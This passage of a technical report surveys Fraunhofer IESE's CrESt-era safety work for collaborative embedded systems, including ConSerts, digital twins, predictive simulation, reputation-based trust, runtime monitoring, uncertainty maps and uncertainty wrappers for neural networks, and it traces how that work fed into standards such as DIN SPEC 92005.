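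Finally, engineers have to foresee the hazards and the possible reactions. Schneider and Trapp describe ConSerts as mostly suited to closed ecosystems, in which all kinds of collaboration are known in advance even if the particular partners are not. In the truck example, one guarantee covers failure of the wheel sensors, but none covers failure of the engine-based calculation. If that calculation fails, neither of the leader's guarantees holds and the platoon ends, even though the wheel sensors still work. Ending the platoon is safe but inconvenient. A hazard that nobody considered is more serious, because the ConSert has no condition that could become false.

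Runtime evidence can cover some problems that arise only when systems combine. For example, two position signals may look independent although both come from the same receiver. Schneider and Trapp propose a protocol that traces each service back through the group to find such common elements. But an engineer has to know that independence matters and ask for the check, as with the shared power supply in a component fault tree.

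Existing standards are also an obstacle. According to Trapp, the general functional safety standard IEC 61508 prohibits dynamic reconfiguration, and standards require engineers to consider every operating mode of every collaborating system. ConSerts come closer to meeting these rules than a system that generates its own responses would, because experts check every variant in advance. However, the final combination still forms after the assessment.

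### ConSerts after CrESt

IESE continued to develop ConSerts as part of Digital Dependability Identities (DDIs). A DDI is a machine-readable package of a system's safety claims, the evidence for them and the system's demands on other systems. The manufacturer maintains it over the system's lifetime. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues proposed the idea in *WAP* (2021, first published in 2015) with partners from the University of Hull, Siemens and the Austrian engineering company AVL. They called ConSerts an "embryonic" form of DDI and conceded that ConSerts still lacked the required maturity.

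The truck example followed in 2020, with AVL and the universities of Hull and York. Reich and colleagues derived the trucks' ConSerts step by step from hazard analysis, fault trees and a safety case. They also say that the Open Safety Metamodel from the SPES projects strongly influenced how DDIs represent evidence.

A year later, *Live in ConSerts* (Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos, 2021) presented a tool that turns a ConSert into program code and described a trial of it on a robot-assisted manufacturing case. Fraunhofer IESE's handbook describes a robot that picks parts from boxes while a person works nearby. The robot requires the area around it to stay free of people for at least as long as it needs to stop. A laser scanner guarantees a time that depends on the size of the zone it monitors. At the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, every extra 1.6 metres of zone adds one second.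 If the guaranteed time is too short for full speed, the robot can work at a lower speed.

This example combines the two versions from CrESt. Software evaluates the contracts continuously, but one input is a safety engineer's approval of the installation. Engineers can design the ConSerts in safeTbox and export them to the code generator.

The handbook also shows that the work was unfinished in 2022. Its demonstration ran on a version of the Robot Operating System that is unsuitable for safety-critical use. IESE could not yet validate the step that turns the generated code into an executable program, and had not fully integrated ConSerts into DDIs.

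There is little evidence of commercial use. Schneider and Trapp wrote in 2018 that their approach had proved successful in several industrial applications involving independent certification bodies, but they did not name any. Fraunhofer IESE offers companies methods, runtime libraries and protocols on its *ConSerts* page, but does not name any customers there either.

Recent standards and guidelines support parts of the underlying idea. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) cite a recommended practice from the certification company DNV that takes a modular approach to the assurance of AI-enabled systems. They also cite UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, which requires a safety case for the whole life cycle. Together, these documents support modular and regularly updated safety cases in general, but companies could meet such requirements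 without ConSerts.

Research has since moved towards assessing more of the risk at runtime. In a September 2025 talk, Trapp, now at the sister institute Fraunhofer IKS, presented systems that adapt to a runtime assessment of risk (Trapp (2025)). But *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, found that dynamic safety cases still had few practical applications. In June 2026 Jan Reich, by then head of safety at IESE, gave a talk on continuous digital certification for automated driving, and the programme of the Autonomous Vehicle Technology Expo (2026) described it as an ecosystem of the future.

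## Simulation, trust and uncertainty estimates during operation

Assessors usually certify a system's design, but the finished system can behave differently on the road. In *Creating Trust in Collaborative Embedded Systems* (2021), Akili, Cioroaica and colleagues warn of "timing bombs", malicious code hidden in a component that passes every systematic test and misbehaves only later. A carmaker that buys the component as a black box cannot search it for such code.

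Software that works correctly can also receive wrong information. *Supporting the Creation of Digital Twins for CESs* (Cioroaica, Kuhn and Dimitrov, 2021) describes a vehicle that receives a value of 7 metres for the gap to the vehicle in front when the real gap is 5 metres. It may accelerate until its own sensors show that it is too close, and then brake hard. This wastes the fuel that the platoon was meant to save and can cause a crash.

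Of the remedies pursued in CrESt, IESE concentrated on simulation and on error estimates for machine-learning components, while other partners worked on monitoring and on a catalogue of known uncertainties.

### A model car among virtual ones

Akili and colleagues argue that nobody could drive billions of platooning scenarios on real roads, so most testing has to happen in simulation. IESE's platform for this is FERAL, which couples simulators and models of different levels of detail. It dates from 2013, four years before CrESt began.

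In the CrESt set-up, the follower is a small ANKI model car on a track, and the leader and all other vehicles exist only in software. An infrared sensor under the car reads codes in the track. Whenever the car crosses a checkpoint, it reports its lane and track segment by Bluetooth. FERAL combines these reports with a coarse model of the car to form a digital twin, a simulation model that stays linked to a real system and receives data from it.

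The platooning software under test has to adjust the follower's speed if the virtual leader speeds up. If it fails and causes a virtual crash, nothing is damaged. The simulator sends commands to the model car, and the car's position reports update the twin. A test designer assembles the scenario from graphical blocks, and a game engine displays the result.

The prototype shows that engineers can test platooning software on real hardware among virtual partners. Akili and colleagues don't report how many scenarios they ran or whether they found any faults. The twin depends on its coarse model between checkpoints, and a toy car brakes differently from a loaded truck. The set-up can therefore expose errors in the software's logic, but it cannot establish a safe distance between trucks.

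### Simulating ahead of the vehicle

Some situations arise only on the road, so Akili and colleagues also propose running simulations in the vehicle as it drives. Engineers write a simplified model of the platooning software that defines a range of acceptable outputs for each input and internal state, and can also cover timing and communication. The model leaves out most of the detail, so the onboard computer can run it faster than real time and predict some effects of a decision before the vehicle acts on it, a technique called predictive simulation.

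The computer can run the model on a fixed set of situations or on a forecast of the current one. If the lead truck is approaching an obstacle, for example, the computer predicts what the sensors will measure over the next few moments and checks whether the software would send suitable speed commands to the followers. If not, the truck may still have time to override the software.

Dynamic safeguarding checks the actual software by running it in parallel with the model and comparing their behaviour. In an emergency stop, for example, the braking force must stay within limits already validated in simulation. If the software deviates considerably, a decision component stops it and switches to a more trusted fallback.

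This check could catch a timing bomb as soon as an output left the permitted range, even if nobody had suspected the code. It would miss a harmful output within the range, so the protection depends on how well the engineers chose the limits. It also has to be fast, because a half-second delay would use up 11 metres of the 14-metre gap in the earlier ConSert example. The model, the comparison and the fallback also become safety-critical, so their developers have to meet the matching ASIL requirements.

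Akili and colleagues present both techniques as concepts. Unlike the test set-up with the model car, neither comes with a description of a working trial.

### Reputation and first encounters

Predictive simulation could also help a vehicle decide how much to trust another vehicle. If the leader behaves as the follower's simulation predicts, the leader's reputation rises and the follower may drive closer.

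Cioroaica and colleagues, two of them from IESE and one from Siemens, extend this idea to the companies and users around the vehicles. A component starts with its manufacturer's reputation and then gains or loses reputation in verification scenarios. A vehicle approaching a platoon requests a digital twin of the platoon and its surroundings, and checks whether its own goals are compatible. Both destination and timing have to match. If the vehicle activates its internal functions every 200 milliseconds, it may have trouble synchronising with a platoon that exchanges information every 100 milliseconds. A vehicle that reports a 5-metre gap as 7 metres would receive a negative score and lose access.

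These scenarios appear under the heading "Demonstration", but they are examples on paper. The paper doesn't specify the algorithms that calculate reputation, and it leaves the detailed interactions and the deployment to future work.

Reputation offers little protection against a timing bomb, because a component containing one can earn a good score until the code activates. In *Trusting the Untrustable*, a talk at Siemens in May 2020, Cioroaica showed software agents replacing a system's functions one at a time. Gradual replacement would limit the damage a single untrustworthy agent could do.

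Reputation also helps little when two vehicles meet for the first time. *Building Trust in Ecosystems and Ecosystem Components* (Cioroaica, 2026), a dissertation completed in Kaiserslautern in 2025, focuses on this case and presents strategies for judging the vehicles' combined behaviour in real time. It also considers wireless software updates, which make the problem more common because a truck's earlier reputation only partly applies once its software changes.

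### Monitoring by Humboldt University and Fraunhofer FOKUS

IESE wrote the chapter on trust with Humboldt University in Berlin and Fraunhofer FOKUS. The chapter doesn't credit its parts to individual authors, but the part on monitoring builds on earlier papers by its Humboldt and FOKUS authors. That part covers transport robots that hold an auction for each job. Every robot has its own monitor, and the monitors exchange messages, so the fleet needs no central supervisor.

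One technique requires each robot to supply its own bid and the results of all the other robots along with its result. A checker then confirms that the robots agree on the winner, that the winner exists and that no other robot bid more. Users have to trust only the checker, which is simple enough to verify formally.

The other technique calculates how much time remains before a deadline. Akili and colleagues report that during several days of monitoring in a real factory, the robots in some cases repeatedly came close to missing a ten-minute limit before they missed it. An operator could take these near misses as an early sign that the fleet needs more robots. The chapter contains no comparable field experience for predictive simulation.

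### A map of known uncertainties

A monitor is useful only if engineers know what it should detect. For the adaptable factory, TU Kaiserslautern and Bosch developed the U-Map, which links uncertainties that may occur at runtime to possible hazards, and those hazards to countermeasures.

One entry in the map in Möhrle's slides concerns a machine with an incomplete description of its services, which creates the hazard that it may move unexpectedly. The safety engineer has to find the gap by hand during the safety analysis, and first tries to remove the uncertainty by checking each description and adding what is missing. The map also includes reduced motion and an immediate stop as responses.

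According to Moncada and colleagues, the map links many uncertainties to even more hazards, but to only a rather small set of countermeasures. This keeps it practical, because engineers don't have to design a separate reaction to every uncertainty. But the researchers concede that it is difficult to make the map complete, since it relies on published lists of uncertainties that may be incomplete themselves. Some of its probabilities are subjective and may be imprecise.

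One of those lists is EURECA, the 2019 classification that Cioroaica wrote with five researchers from other institutions. Four of its eight classes concern differences in vocabulary between systems, and the other four concern the content of a message.

*Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering* (Bandyszak, Jöckel et al., 2021) illustrates EURECA with an electric vehicle trying to join a platoon led by a combustion-engine vehicle. The electric vehicle may announce the goal of reaching the next charging station, a term missing from the leader's software. On a steep descent it may also report a growing range, because braking recharges the battery. The leader's software is designed for a falling range and would treat the correct figure as inconsistent. EURECA's developers had evaluated it only for vehicles but expected it to work for factories and power generation too.

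### Putting a limit on the errors of a neural network

A vehicle needs the current speed limit to join a platoon, and a neural network may read it from a camera image of a traffic sign. Developers cannot specify the right answer for every possible combination of pixels, so no amount of testing or better vocabulary can remove all risk of error.

IESE's uncertainty wrapper adds to each result an upper limit on the probability that the result is wrong. It surrounds the existing machine-learning model and requires no changes to it. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) sets out the mathematics. Kläs and Sembach were both at IESE, and Fraunhofer's publication database lists the paper under CrESt. The paper acknowledges that BMBF grant 01IS16043E funded parts of the work. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs,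 2018) acknowledges the same grant and names CrESt.

Kläs attributes errors to the model itself, to poor input data or to use outside the intended scope. He also explains that a separate wrapper makes sense because training tends to discard details such as an image's low resolution, which don't help a model recognise the sign but are useful for judging how likely an error is.

Engineers choose conditions that may affect the model's accuracy, such as rain, backlight or a dirty lens. A decision tree then divides the operating conditions into groups. For each group, the engineers count the model's errors on test data and calculate an upper bound for the error rate. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) stress that the test data must represent the intended use and must not have been used to build the tree.

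Suppose a group contains 1,000 representative, independent test images and the model makes no errors on them. If the true error rate were u, the probability of this result would be (1 − u)^1000. Setting that probability to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 0.3%. The test does not prove that the rate is zero, because a model with a 0.3% error rate would pass it about one time in twenty.

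Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, a CrESt poster, use a much stricter confidence level of 99.99% in their example. The network reports a speed limit of 50 in three situations:

| Situation | Upper limit on the probability of error |
|---|---|
| Germany, dry | 0.2% |
| Germany, 7 mm of rain per hour | 1.7% |
| New York, dry | 100% |

At this confidence level, engineers would need about 4,600 test images without an error to reach 0.2% for the dry group alone. More groups make the estimates more specific, but each group needs its own test images.

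The wrapper uses the satellite position to recognise that the car in New York is outside the intended scope. Since no one can collect representative data for every place and situation outside the scope, Kläs and Sembach assume that the model is always wrong there. If s is the probability of being outside the scope and q is the error bound inside it, the combined bound is:

1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

With s at 1% and q at 0.2%, the result is about 1.2%. Doubt about the scope then matters more than the measured errors.

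### Where the bound stops holding

The error bound applies only if the test images are a fair sample of what the camera will record. Correct readings of German signs, however many, give no information about American ones. A position check solves this problem, but signs can also change within a country. Kläs notes that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A wrapper that checked only position and weather would still give the low estimate for a new sign on a dry German road, although the test data did not include that sign.

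The bound is also an average for the whole group. A sign with a sticker on it may be much harder to read than the others, but the estimate will not reflect this unless the tree accounts for stickers. And consecutive video frames of one sign are not independent tests.

In 2024 Fraunhofer IESE described a way to detect unfamiliar conditions by comparing the statistical distribution of operational data with that of the training data. A large distance between the two serves as a warning. The comparison needs a sample of operational data, so it suits a lasting change, such as fog, better than a single unknown sign.

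IESE has also refined the wrapper. Gerber and colleagues worked on the abrupt jumps in the uncertainty estimate when a condition such as rainfall crosses a boundary in the decision tree. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to successive measurements from one source. Ten images of a sign provide more information than one, but a dirty lens can degrade all ten, so engineers cannot simply multiply the error probabilities.

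### From CrESt to standards

The wrapper has also been used outside vehicles. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues worked with researchers at Fraunhofer IZI in Leipzig to apply it to flow cytometry, a method of analysing cells.

In the car industry, IESE and the engineering company IAV applied the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components and held several workshops for IAV staff. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* page argues that uncertainty estimates for the current situation can improve performance or availability, because a system doesn't always have to assume the worst case. The page gives no measured results from IAV and doesn't mention a product that uses the wrapper.

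The method has had a clearer influence on standards. In January 2024, the German standards institute DIN published DIN SPEC 92005 on uncertainty in machine learning. Kläs was deputy chairman of the group that wrote it. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* page, the document covers several approaches and uses wrappers as one example of how to meet its requirements, so companies can follow it without adopting IESE's method.

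IESE is also involved in UncertAInty, a 30-month project with partners from industry, research and standardisation. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* page says the project contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international technical specification still in development.
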